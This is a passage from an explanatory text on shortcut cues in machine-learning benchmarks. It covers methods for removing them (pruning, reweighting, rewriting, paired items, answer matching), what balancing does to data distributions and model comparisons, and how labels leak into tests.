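The filters removed the questions that were easiest to guess, so a lower score without video is expected. The difference between the scores with and without video is more informative, since it should grow if the remaining questions depend more on the video. Removing half the questions can also change this difference by chance, so the filters should be compared with random removal of the same number of questions. Over ten random removals, the difference averaged 12.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The increase to 16.7 therefore came from which questions the filters removed.

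The automatic method did less well. When it removed the same share of questions, working within each question type, the difference was 14.1 to 14.7. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to learn, deleting 100 questions raised the difference from 6.7 to 7.5. That increase is well within the range of 1,000 random removals, so it is not evidence that the method worked.

The benefit also depends on the model being tested. For five of the seven models, including LLaVA-Video-7B before fine-tuning, the filtered version changed the difference by at most 2.2 points. The two models with large increases already had the highest scores without video.

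There is no single correct set of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues also built a faster stress test from hand-made features such as an object's typical size. When the two versions of the test each picked 200 questions from VSI-Bench, only about 19 were the same, although this may be partly because they ranked the questions by different scores. Removing questions can also create new patterns in the answers, so Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the stress test on any pruned version. They had not done this for their own.

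### Reweighting

Schuster and colleagues kept all of FEVER's training claims but made some count for more. Each claim i gets an extra weight αᵢ of zero or more. The weighted share of label c among the claims that contain a phrase w is then

b(w, c) = Σ (1 + αᵢ) over claims with w and label c ÷ Σ (1 + αᵢ) over all claims with w

A program chooses a weight αᵢ for each claim i to minimise the sum, over all phrases, of the largest such share, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. During training, the model's error on claim i is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ. The weights depend only on the data, so they work with any model that learns by reducing an error.

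Reweighting lowered the refuted share for "did not" from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected for three labels. To see what that takes, suppose 100 claims contain the phrase, 83 of them refuted, and only the other 17 gain weight. Each of the 17 would have to count about nine times:

83 / (83 + 17 × 9.07) = 0.35

If one of those 17 claims has the wrong label, the mistake also counts nine times. Reweighting can't help if a phrase occurs with only one label, as "nobody is" does in SNLI, because that label's share is 100% whatever the weights are.

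Schuster and colleagues tested the method on their symmetric set, in which every claim appears once with each label. ESIM's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 55.9% to 59.3% and BERT's from 58.3% to 61.6%. Both scores are still much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the models' scores on FEVER. The margin of error on each score is more than three points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although both models improved by about the same amount.

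On FEVER's own development data, ESIM fell from 80.8% to 76.0% and BERT from 86.2% to 84.6%. Some loss is expected because the development claims contain the same cues.

### Rewriting

Another approach is to make small edits to existing items and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes a cue. Consider a word that an edit leaves in place, in a dataset with two labels. If a share p of the original items with that word have the label "true", and edits change the label with probability s, the share among the edited items is

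p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Suppose p is 0.9. If the edits never change the label, p′ is also 0.9. If they always change it, p′ is 0.1, and the word is now an equally strong cue for the other label. p′ equals 0.5 only when the edits change the label half the time. The full result also covers words that the edits add or remove, and it leads to the same practical advice, that edits should flip the label about half the time for every word.

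Gardner and colleagues checked this on edited items from two earlier datasets. For the median word in BoolQ's yes/no questions, the label had changed in 43% of the edited questions containing it. Many words in the original questions were significantly linked to "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were linked to either answer.

For IMDb, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, every edit changed the label, but the words were as strongly linked to the labels as before, probably because the easiest way to reverse a review is to change the words that express the opinion. If "amazing" becomes "terrible" whenever a positive review becomes negative, "terrible" is still a cue for a negative review.

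The proof assumes that whether an edit changes a word is independent of whether it changes the label. The IMDb example shows how easily this assumption fails, and Gardner and colleagues say that people's edits can't realistically meet it. They treat the result as a guideline and recommend tracking both the flip rate and the word statistics during editing.

Edited text also needs new labels, because a change in style can change the facts. Namjoo and colleagues had this problem while building their surface-flipped test set. In their revised prompt, they warn the language model against a "false" answer about ostriches that began "There is no head-burying behavior", which is true because ostriches don't bury their heads. Of the 240 pairs the model generated for that set, 131 remained after automatic checks, deduplication and verification against sources. Pruning avoids this work because it keeps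 only text that people have already checked.

### Pairing each item with its opposite

Edits that always flip the label can still remove a cue if the dataset also keeps the original items, because a word that appears in both versions then occurs equally often with each label. The symmetric FEVER set uses this principle, but Schuster and colleagues considered writing a large training set by hand too expensive.

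Román Jaimes automated the work for SNLI. The program picks hypotheses with strong cue phrases, leaves them unchanged, and has GPT-5 mini edit the premise until the label changes. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the original premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline, and the edited premise puts the trampoline inside. Two language models then check each new pair, and the program keeps it only if both approve. Román Jaimes also checked some of the validation pairs by hand.

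In the resulting validation set, exactly half of the items containing "nobody is" are labeled contradiction. A hypothesis-only model can't get both versions of an item right, because it gives both the same label.

Román Jaimes then fine-tuned an SNLI-trained ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, on 14,631 such original items and their edited versions. The model got both versions right for 81.0% of validation items, up from 63.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When the training data also included an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn for each pass, the model still got both versions right for 81.0% of items, and its SNLI accuracy fell only to 88.4%.

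The 81.0% may overstate what the model learned about entailment, because the same program made the training and validation pairs. If edited premises have a recognisable style, a model could learn that "nobody is" means contradiction after an original premise and entailment after an edited one. It would then label both versions correctly without comparing the sentences. The style would also be a cue by itself, because no edited pair is labelled neutral. Training a classifier to distinguish edited premises from original ones would show whether such a shortcut is available.

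### Replacing the options with free answers

Another option for question benchmarks is to change the format. Chandak and colleagues recommend what they call answer matching, in which a model is given only the question and answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether the reply matches a reference answer. Without a list of options, the model can't pick the odd one out or choose the answer that is worded like a true one.

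They first tested it on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| How the answers were graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching to a reference answer | 0.97 |
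| DeepSeek V3 matching to a reference answer | 0.98 |

A small model given the correct answer graded better than a model hundreds of times larger that wasn't given it. On two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Removing the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of models on both benchmarks.

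The extra grading cost little. The total cost of evaluating 17 models was no higher than for multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

Many existing multiple-choice questions can't be answered properly without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share of science and mathematics among the rest. They didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by replying vaguely or giving several answers at once.

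Answer matching can't repair an entailment benchmark, where the answer is just one of the labels. It also wouldn't remove all of TruthfulQA's cues, because a model that outputs "nothing happens" for every question about a superstition would still often match the reference.

### Costs and weaknesses compared

| Method | Cost | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLite | one strong model to train, then many small classifiers | a large dataset that can lose most of its items | removes easy items along with shortcuts, and may treat models unequally |
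| Audit-Prune | very low | pairs of answers and a list of suspected features | misses every cue that isn't on the list |
| Stress-test pruning | about 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, per round | a part of the input to hide, and a random-removal control | different models flag different questions, and removal may create new patterns |
| Reweighting | low | training data with some counterexamples to each cue | magnifies labelling mistakes, and leaves the test set as it was |
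| Rewriting | minutes of expert time per item, or a language model plus checking | new labels, and edits that flip them about half the time | edits bring in new cues or wrong labels |
| Pairing | high by hand, moderate with language models | an opposite version of every item | cues remain in the combination of the two texts, or in the style of the edits |
| Answer matching | about the same as multiple choice | specific questions with one correct answer | excludes many questions, and models may learn to fool the grader |

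## What removing shortcuts does to the natural distribution of the data

Most of these repairs change how often certain wordings appear with each label. If a cue came from crowd workers' habits, removing it does little harm. But some cues come from the subject itself, and a dataset without them no longer looks like ordinary examples of the task. Logic problems are the clearest case, because a program can generate them without a human writer, so their cues can't come from crowd workers' habits.

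### A cue that follows from logic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a set of artificial problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts, if-then rules and a query, and the task is to decide whether the query follows. Suppose Alice is smart and cautious, and the rules are "if smart, then evil" and "if smart and cautious, then sad". Then "Alice is sad" is provable, but "Alice is happy" isn't. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, so general knowledge doesn't help. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules, and one to three conditions per rule. The hardest problems take six steps of reasoning.

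The number of rules still predicts the label. Adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, a property logicians call monotonicity, so queries with more rules are provable more often. The same goes for queries with more facts and for those whose rules have fewer conditions. These cues should appear in any collection of such problems that isn't deliberately designed to avoid them, so more careful construction alone would not remove them.

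Picking problems uniformly at random would be useless, since over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rule-Priority first sets the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills them in at random and works out the label. Label-Priority first sets which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with that. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic.

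They generated 560,000 problems with each method, trained BERT on one set at a time, and tested it on both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

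Logic works the same way in both sets, so a model that had learned it should do well on both. BERT is large enough to do so, since it solved every problem when Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. Training on both sets together didn't fix the failure. BERT then scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority that allows more alternative proofs. This result is about what such labels teach a model. BERT was already small in 2022, so the result doesn't show a limit on what current language models can work out.

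### The arithmetic of balancing

In the Rule-Priority data, deleting problems until the labels are equally common at each rule count makes long problems much rarer. Of the 2,322 problems with exactly 80 rules, 92.7% are provable, which leaves about 170 unprovable ones. Balancing can therefore keep only about 170 of each, or 339 problems in total. Among the problems with 38 rules, the labels are already almost even, so 6,822 of 6,860 remain. There were about three 38-rule problems for every 80-rule problem before balancing, and there are about twenty afterwards.

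Keeping the original spread requires generating more problems to begin with. If a share p of a group is provable, the rarer label makes up min(p, 1 − p) of it, and the balanced group can keep twice that share. To end up with as many problems as before, you need to start with k times as many, where

k = 1 / (2 · min(p, 1 − p))

For the 80-rule problems, k is 1 / (2 × 0.073), or about 6.8. The group with the most lopsided labels determines k for the whole dataset. Balancing several cues together divides the data into narrower groups, in which the labels are more lopsided still. Zhang and colleagues give this example, where average rule length counts each fact as a rule with one condition:

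| Group of problems | Share provable | k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average rule length 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| the same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These values of k are minimums, because other combinations may be more lopsided. They also cover only three cues, and Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody could list every cue.

Even for one cue, balancing covered only the problems with up to 80 rules, about 90% of the data. This required generating 5.6 million problems, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 200 hours. This is feasible for a program but not for human writers, because with a k of 55.6, a dataset the size of SNLI would need about 32 million hand-written pairs.

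Collecting more data from the same source cannot balance some cues. In TruthfulQA, "nothing" appears only in true answers, so p is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The only ways to balance the word exactly are to delete every answer that contains it or to write false answers that use it.

Training on the balanced Rule-Priority data raised BERT's accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. Its accuracy on the natural distribution, the original unbalanced Rule-Priority problems, also rose from 95.5% to 97.0%. But 68.1% is far below the 99.0% that BERT reached when it trained on Label-Priority data, probably because many other cues remained.

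The model trained on unbalanced data scored 88.3% on balanced six-step problems, 7.2 points lower than on unbalanced ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must have been using the number of rules. That probably explains most of the drop, but the model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced problems, so they may be slightly harder.

### Which correlations are spurious?

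The z-test for suspicious words is based on Gardner and colleagues' view that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. They concede that the link between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. They consider it a problem only when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

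Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that researchers use "spurious" in at least three senses. A spurious correlation can be one with no apparent reason, like the one between "cat" and the contradiction label in SNLI, or one that fails in new contexts. Gardner and colleagues use the term for any correlation between a word and a label. The correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is spurious in this third sense, but it has an obvious reason.

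Their first objection is that balancing single words isn't enough. Take a training set of four phrases, where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it will then probably call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Removing that shortcut means balancing pairs of words too, and the same argument then applies to longer combinations.

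The second objection is that balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Digits | Label under XOR | Label of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four examples, as with Feng and colleagues' code words, only the two digits together determine the label. Balancing the pairs adds, for each example, another with the same digits and the opposite label. Every pair of digits then has both labels, so the digits no longer determine the label. Likewise, if the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing all combinations of up to n words removes everything a model could learn from.

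This is a good argument against balancing everything, but many benchmarks don't need that. The symmetric FEVER test set balances every combination of words within the claim and within the evidence, but not across the two. The label still depends on how they fit together, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Entailment and evidence-based fact-checking benchmarks can therefore balance each text separately and stop there. That doesn't work for TruthfulQA, because many of its answers are true or false whatever the question.

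Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth learning. People leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. "Who is the president of the U.S.?" doesn't include a year, so a reader assumes the present. People are usually happy to receive a gift, although a particular person may hate a particular gift. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would teach a model that receiving a gift is unrelated to how people feel.

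Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that defaults can mislead, as when people assume Istanbul is Turkey's capital because it is the biggest city. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults. They also recognise that balancing removes some shortcuts and can help models generalise, but they would rather have datasets with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer or ask for more information.

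### Asking whether the word changes the label

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes harmful correlations from harmless ones by asking whether changing the word would change the correct label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" are both common in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Another group of reviewers might well dislike pizza, but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is therefore more likely to fail on new data, so it is the one to remove.

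An example based on Eisenstein's model of such sentences shows what removing the link between adjectives and labels would do to the data. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and 90% of both positive and negative reviews are plain statements like "was delicious" or "was disappointing". The other 10% use a negation, like "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Negation then gives no information about the label, but 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive.

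One way to break that link is to leave the positive reviews alone and rewrite the negative ones so that 90% of them say things like "wasn't delicious". Positive adjectives are then equally common in both groups, but 90% of the reviews with a negation are negative, so the negation now predicts the label instead. To keep both the adjective and the negation from predicting the label, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones must contain a negation, and few people write reviews that way.

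Negation is a difficult case. Adding "not" to a sentence usually changes the label, so by this test its correlation with the label isn't spurious. But the link between negation and contradiction was one of the discoveries that started research on shortcuts. Eisenstein concludes that treating negation differently from adjectives needs further justification, and that finding harmful correlations always requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like negation, which affect the label, are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza", which don't.

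Removing the cue from entailment data may be justified because the cue isn't natural in the first place. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions. If so, balancing negation makes SNLI more natural, whereas it makes TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions less natural. The survey's claim about natural text is plausible but needs direct measurement, because the two studies it cites here analysed benchmarks.

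### What balancing does to a test

A test of whether a model uses a shortcut needs enough items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It doesn't have to resemble natural data, but if it doesn't, its score no longer estimates how often the model would be right in ordinary use.

Suppose a model gets 98% of SimpleLogic's provable 80-rule problems right, but only 60% of the unprovable ones. With the original mix of labels, its accuracy on these problems is

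0.927 × 98% + 0.073 × 60% = 95.2%

With equal numbers of each label, the model's accuracy is 79%. Accuracy at the original label rates predicts performance on similar data, while the balanced figure gives the model's weakness more weight. If the designer balanced the test by deleting problems at random within each group, anyone who knows the original label rates can calculate both figures.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* describes how comparisons between models are affected when a filter chooses test items by how hard they are for one model. The researchers used AFLite to filter the evaluation data of SNLI, MultiNLI and two commonsense benchmarks. Each of 18 models in turn supplied the embeddings for the filter, and the researchers tested separately trained copies of all 18 on every filtered set.

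Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI data. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Part of that change is probably noise, because scores on the hardest filtered sets were so close that a few items could change a model's rank.

The researchers compared each model's rank on the full data with its rank on the set it had filtered. All but the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, dropped several places on the filtered set, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, so a filtered test makes the model that filtered it look worse relative to its competitors.

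Tests that people write to fool a model have a similar problem. For the second and third rounds of ANLI, workers wrote hypotheses that RoBERTa-large would get wrong. On those rounds, a newly trained RoBERTa-large scored well below chance, while most other models scored around chance. Few datasets of this kind exist, so the evidence is weaker than for filtering.

Filtering also favours items that people disagree about. On SNLI and MultiNLI, the stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators had agreed on the remaining items. Some of these items may be hard but correct, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering with several models at once wouldn't solve this problem, because every strong filter favoured disputed items, though it might treat the models more equally. The researchers advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the filtered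 dataset is.

### What balancing does to a training set

Removing a cue from training data raises the question of what the model learns instead. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this on artificial tasks with two planted cues. One was a particular word or number that went with a label. The other was a match between the two texts, such as the same last number in both. They trained BERT with three methods that discourage a model from using the first cue, as if they didn't know about the second.

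The table shows results for one method that gives less weight to training examples the known cue makes easy. The cue columns give the probability that the model's answer matches the cue, where 0.5 means the cue has no influence. The last column gives accuracy on items without the cues.

| Task | Known cue: before → after | Hidden cue: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which list starts with the larger number? | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
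| Which list's first five numbers have the larger sum? | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Does a statement with "and" and "or" follow? | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
| Whom does a pronoun refer to? | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

The method reduced the model's reliance on the known cue in all four tasks, but in three of them the model then relied much more on the hidden one. On the pronoun task, it followed the hidden cue completely and learned nothing about pronouns. More surprisingly, BERT also followed the hidden cue on the "and" and "or" task, which it could solve almost perfectly without any cue. Ravichander and colleagues chose these cues and made them easy to learn, so the effect may differ in size on real datasets. Still, showing that a model relies less on the targeted cue is not enough to show that it has learned the task.

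According to Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, subtle cues survive the filtering of a training set but are harder to find, so researchers can't easily tell whether a model has learned to ignore them. They suggest also training a model on the items where the cues work and testing it on the items where the cues fail.

They used a small RoBERTa model to divide MultiNLI in several ways. One division treats the items that a hypothesis-only model finds hardest as the counterexamples. Another groups similar items together and treats those whose label differs from the most common one in their group as the counterexamples. In both cases about 79% of the training data was left after removing the counterexamples. These are the accuracies of a larger RoBERTa model, in percent:

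| Training data | Test items hard for a hypothesis-only model | Test items with a minority label |
|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| A random subset of the same size | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Only items where the cues work | 68.2 | 50.5 |

Each column uses the same test items, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. The random subset rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause. On ordinary MultiNLI items, the models trained without counterexamples still scored about 88%, compared with 90.4% after training on all the data, so a standard test would barely have revealed the drop.

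The experiment is deliberately harsh, since most real training sets contain some counterexamples. Reif and Schwartz found that restoring a few helped a lot, but further gains took many more. They also stress that nobody should collect biased data on purpose. Their results are a reason to keep counterexamples in a training set, or add more, before deleting ordinary items, because those items also contain the defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to learn.

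The accuracy a model loses on natural data after balancing depends partly on whether it can do the task without the cue. In SimpleLogic, BERT's accuracy on the original data went up after balancing, so it could evidently find a better method than counting rules. On FEVER, both BERT and the weaker ESIM lost accuracy on the ordinary development data after reweighting, and ESIM lost more.

### Measuring the distortion

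Anyone who balances a dataset can measure how much it now differs from the original. The comparison should include random deletion of the same number of items, as in the tests of pruning.

Topics are the easiest place to start. Namjoo and colleagues describe their pruning of TruthfulQA as broad, and all 37 categories did keep at least one pair. But the share that survived ranges from 10% to 100%:

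| Category | Pairs before | Pairs kept | Expected from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Nutrition | 16 | 3 | 9.6 |
| Superstitions | 22 | 6 | 13.3 |
| Fiction | 30 | 11 | 18.1 |
| Law | 64 | 35 | 38.6 |
| Misconceptions | 100 | 78 | 60.3 |
| Advertising | 13 | 12 | 7.8 |

The overall change can be measured as the share of the remaining pairs that would have to switch category to restore the original mix. This share is the total excess in categories that kept more pairs than expected, divided by the number of pairs left. Over all 37 categories, it is 72 / 476, or about 15%. Random deletion would typically give about 6%, so the pruning changed the mix of topics by much more than chance would. Being good at questions about superstitions raises a model's score less on the pruned version.

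Removing shortcuts can also change the mix of question types. The share of TruthfulQA questions marked as adversarial fell slightly, from 53.8% to 50.2%. A dataset's designer could also compare the share of yes/no questions, sentence length, or the number of reasoning steps before and after removal.

Label rates need checking overall and within groups. Pruning whole pairs keeps TruthfulQA at half true and half false. Balancing SimpleLogic, by contrast, cut the share of provable queries among 80-rule problems from 92.7% to 50%. If the designer publishes the original rates, users can reweight their results to match them.

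A change in difficulty is the hardest to interpret, because a repaired test should be harder for models that used the shortcut. Human accuracy and annotator agreement are better guides. If both fall, the repaired test probably retains too many ambiguous or mislabelled items.

Unchanged model scores are not good evidence that a repair worked, because a subset can closely reproduce the original scores and keep all of the original shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues audited a public subset of TruthfulQA whose makers chose its questions to reproduce models' scores on the full benchmark. Its wording predicted the true answers with an AUC of 0.70, the same as for random subsets of about that size.

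## Deciding whether the dataset may be a test, a training set, or neither

A wording cue does more harm in training data than in a test. During training, every item where the cue matches the label rewards a method for using the cue. A method that never saw the dataset's labels can't have learned from them which wordings go with "true". In TruthfulQA, "nothing" appears only in true answers, but this helps a method only if it tends to favor answers containing the word.

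The harm from training also lasts longer, because a cue learned in training stays in the method and affects everything people later use it for. When the cue is in a test, it distorts the score, which a researcher can check by looking separately at the items where the cue misleads.

This argument does not hold if a method has picked up the same shortcut elsewhere. A language model trained to correct misconceptions may favour denials in general, and so score higher on TruthfulQA because of its wording, without having seen any of the questions. A detector that responds to length will do well on HaluEval whatever its training data was. A dataset used only as a test therefore still needs an audit.

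### What changes once a method has seen the labels

In 2021, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 and other models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and none did significantly better than random guessing. Each model scored every answer separately, so it couldn't compare the answers to find the one that differed from the rest. The models could still have used negation as a cue. There is little sign that they did, but their tendency to choose popular misconceptions may have hidden a small gain from it.

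It later became common to show a model all the options at once. TruthfulQA's makers again found little sign of shortcut use, but many of the true answers are denials in both versions they compared, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a preference for denials.

Scores can be much higher when a model sees labelled examples. The two researchers who analysed the original multiple-choice version put 256 worked examples in Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt. The model scored 95.5%, compared with the best reported score at the time of 80.8%.

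Shortcuts may not explain all of this gain. The researchers didn't report the same model's score without examples, so some of the difference may come from using a better model. Examples also teach a model what the benchmark counts as true. Under TruthfulQA's strict standard, "Libras have friendly personalities" is false because it is true only within a belief system. Learning this standard from examples is legitimate. Repeating the experiment with examples that lack the wording cues would help show how much of the gain depends on those cues.

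Lin and colleagues suspected from the start that scores obtained with examples would overstate how truthful a model is on real-world tasks. A model that has learned to expect questions about misconceptions has an advantage it won't have when people ask ordinary questions.

The evidence from VSI-Bench, the benchmark about videos of indoor scenes, is clearer because Brown and colleagues tested the same model before and after training. They used the benchmark's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it was given the video and by 18.8 without it.

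| Points gained from fine-tuning | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Full VSI-Bench | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| VSI-Bench after filtering | 17.4 | 11.7 |

The training therefore widened the gap between the scores with and without the video by only 1.6 points. The gain of 20.4 points with the video is poor evidence of better spatial understanding, because the model gained nearly as much without it. The model may still use the video when it has one, since it could reach the same answers in different ways. On the filtered version, more of the gain required the video.

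The most direct evidence of harm in truth-labelling comes from classifiers that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA's answers. Several then favoured false answers that were worded like true ones.

### How labels get back into a test

A dataset can become a training signal without anyone deciding to train on it. The most obvious way is to put its examples in a prompt, but tuning the prompt on the benchmark also uses its labels, even if the prompt contains no examples. For instance, a researcher might read the wrong answers and then add "beware of common misconceptions" to the prompt.

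Researchers commonly choose a truth probe's layer or threshold by its score on the test, which inflates the reported result. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the probe on each layer guesses at random on 200 pairs. Each layer's score then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the layers' scores are independent, the best of the 32 will average about 57%. Real layers resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

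The usual remedy is to tune on one part of the data and report results on another. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluation bodies, calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result.

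Tuning on some of the benchmark's items and testing on the rest removes the advantage of a layer that scored well by chance, but not the advantage of a wording cue. A layer or prompt that does well on the tuning items because it responds to negation will also do well on the final items, which have the same cue. To keep the whole benchmark as an extrinsic test, a researcher has to tune on a different dataset, ideally one without the same cues.

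Training data from the same source has the same effect, even when it contains no test items, as with VSI-Bench's templates. The overlap is more direct when one benchmark reuses another's items. HaluBench reuses items from HaluEval, so a detector trained on HaluEval may have trained on many of HaluBench's test answers.

Test items can also enter a language model's original training data, because many of them are on the web. Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker tool searches for each question with its correct answer, and it flagged 47% of the TruthfulQA items it checked as appearing online in exact or nearly exact form. In a validation sample, 86% of the flagged items were actually online, but the tool missed many others, so the true share is probably higher. An item's presence online doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it, but models tended to be more accurate on the flagged items.

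Keeping test items secret prevents this. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that keeps its test data from models before the evaluation. But secrecy doesn't help with shortcuts if the same people also wrote a public training set.

Labels can also affect scores through an automatic grader trained on them. TruthfulQA's grader, GPT-judge, was trained on the benchmark's reference answers and about 15,500 model answers that people had graded. If it learned that denials are usually true, it may score a model that denies everything too highly, even though that model never saw a label. Having people grade a sample of that model's answers would reveal the problem.

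The slowest route is through the research community. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that when researchers spend years trying to improve scores on a popular benchmark, they come to favour techniques that suit it. They compare this to tuning repeatedly on the same validation data. Even if every team follows the rules, the methods that stay in use may be those that benefit from the benchmark's quirks.

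### Setting the limits and reporting the results

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft published in January 2026, puts defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks first. Bean and colleagues ask for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. In their review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, only 53% of the papers presented such evidence, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

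For shortcuts, the advice can be turned into six steps:

1. State the intended use. "A test of truthfulness" is too vague. "A comparison of language models that have not used these labels" tells other people when they may rely on the result.
2. Set the acceptable leakage, or how well wording may predict the label, before running the audit. Write down the measure and the limit, and ideally have someone else review them.
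3. Run the audits. Hide part of the input, test single words and other features, and keep related items together in cross-validation.
4. Report the shortcut score beside the model's score, using the same items and measure, with confidence intervals for both.
5. Report the items where the cue misleads separately, and say how many there are.
6. Confirm the result on a second dataset that other people made in a different way. Two datasets from the same writers or templates may share their cues.

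The audit in step 3 can also leak labels. Brown and colleagues' faster stress test uses hand-made features, and some early versions depended on the correct answer to the question being scored. They excluded those features and suggest checking that shuffling the labels of the held-out items leaves all of their feature values unchanged.

Step 2 has no generally accepted limit. Namjoo and colleagues ran their pruning method with ten AUC thresholds between 0.51 and 0.60 and recommend the dataset it produced at 0.53. They argue that wording cues in a cleaned dataset should be at the edge of what a statistical test can detect. For the 476 remaining pairs, the AUC's 95% interval is 0.503 to 0.557, and the p-value is 0.048.

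Whether a cue is statistically detectable depends on the size of the dataset, so detectability alone is a poor criterion for passing a dataset. A better criterion sets a limit on the upper end of the confidence interval, so that a dataset passes only if the data rule out a cue above that limit. With a limit of 0.55, the 476-pair version would narrowly fail.

A test set needs a different kind of limit from a training set. A dataset can contain a fairly strong cue and still test a method that hasn't used its labels, provided that enough items remain where the cue points to the wrong answer. With 300 such items, the margin of error on a score near 50% is 5.7 points, and with 50 it is almost 14. If there are too few of these items to measure a model's accuracy on them, the researcher can't tell whether the model follows the cue.

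The audits can lead to four verdicts:

| What the audits find | Use as a test | Use as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wording predicts little, and the test items have stayed private | yes | yes, with a separate test from another source |
| Wording predicts the label, but many items go against the cue | yes, for methods that have not used the labels | only after repair |
| Wording predicts little, but the test items are widely available online | not for models that may have trained on them | yes |
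| Wording almost determines the label | no | no |

The question-answering part of HaluEval belongs in the last row because of its length cue. Judged by its wording alone, the two-answer version of TruthfulQA belongs in the second row. But about half of its items are online, so it is also a weak test for recent language models, especially if nobody checks whether they have memorised the answers.

### An invented dataset, from audit to verdict

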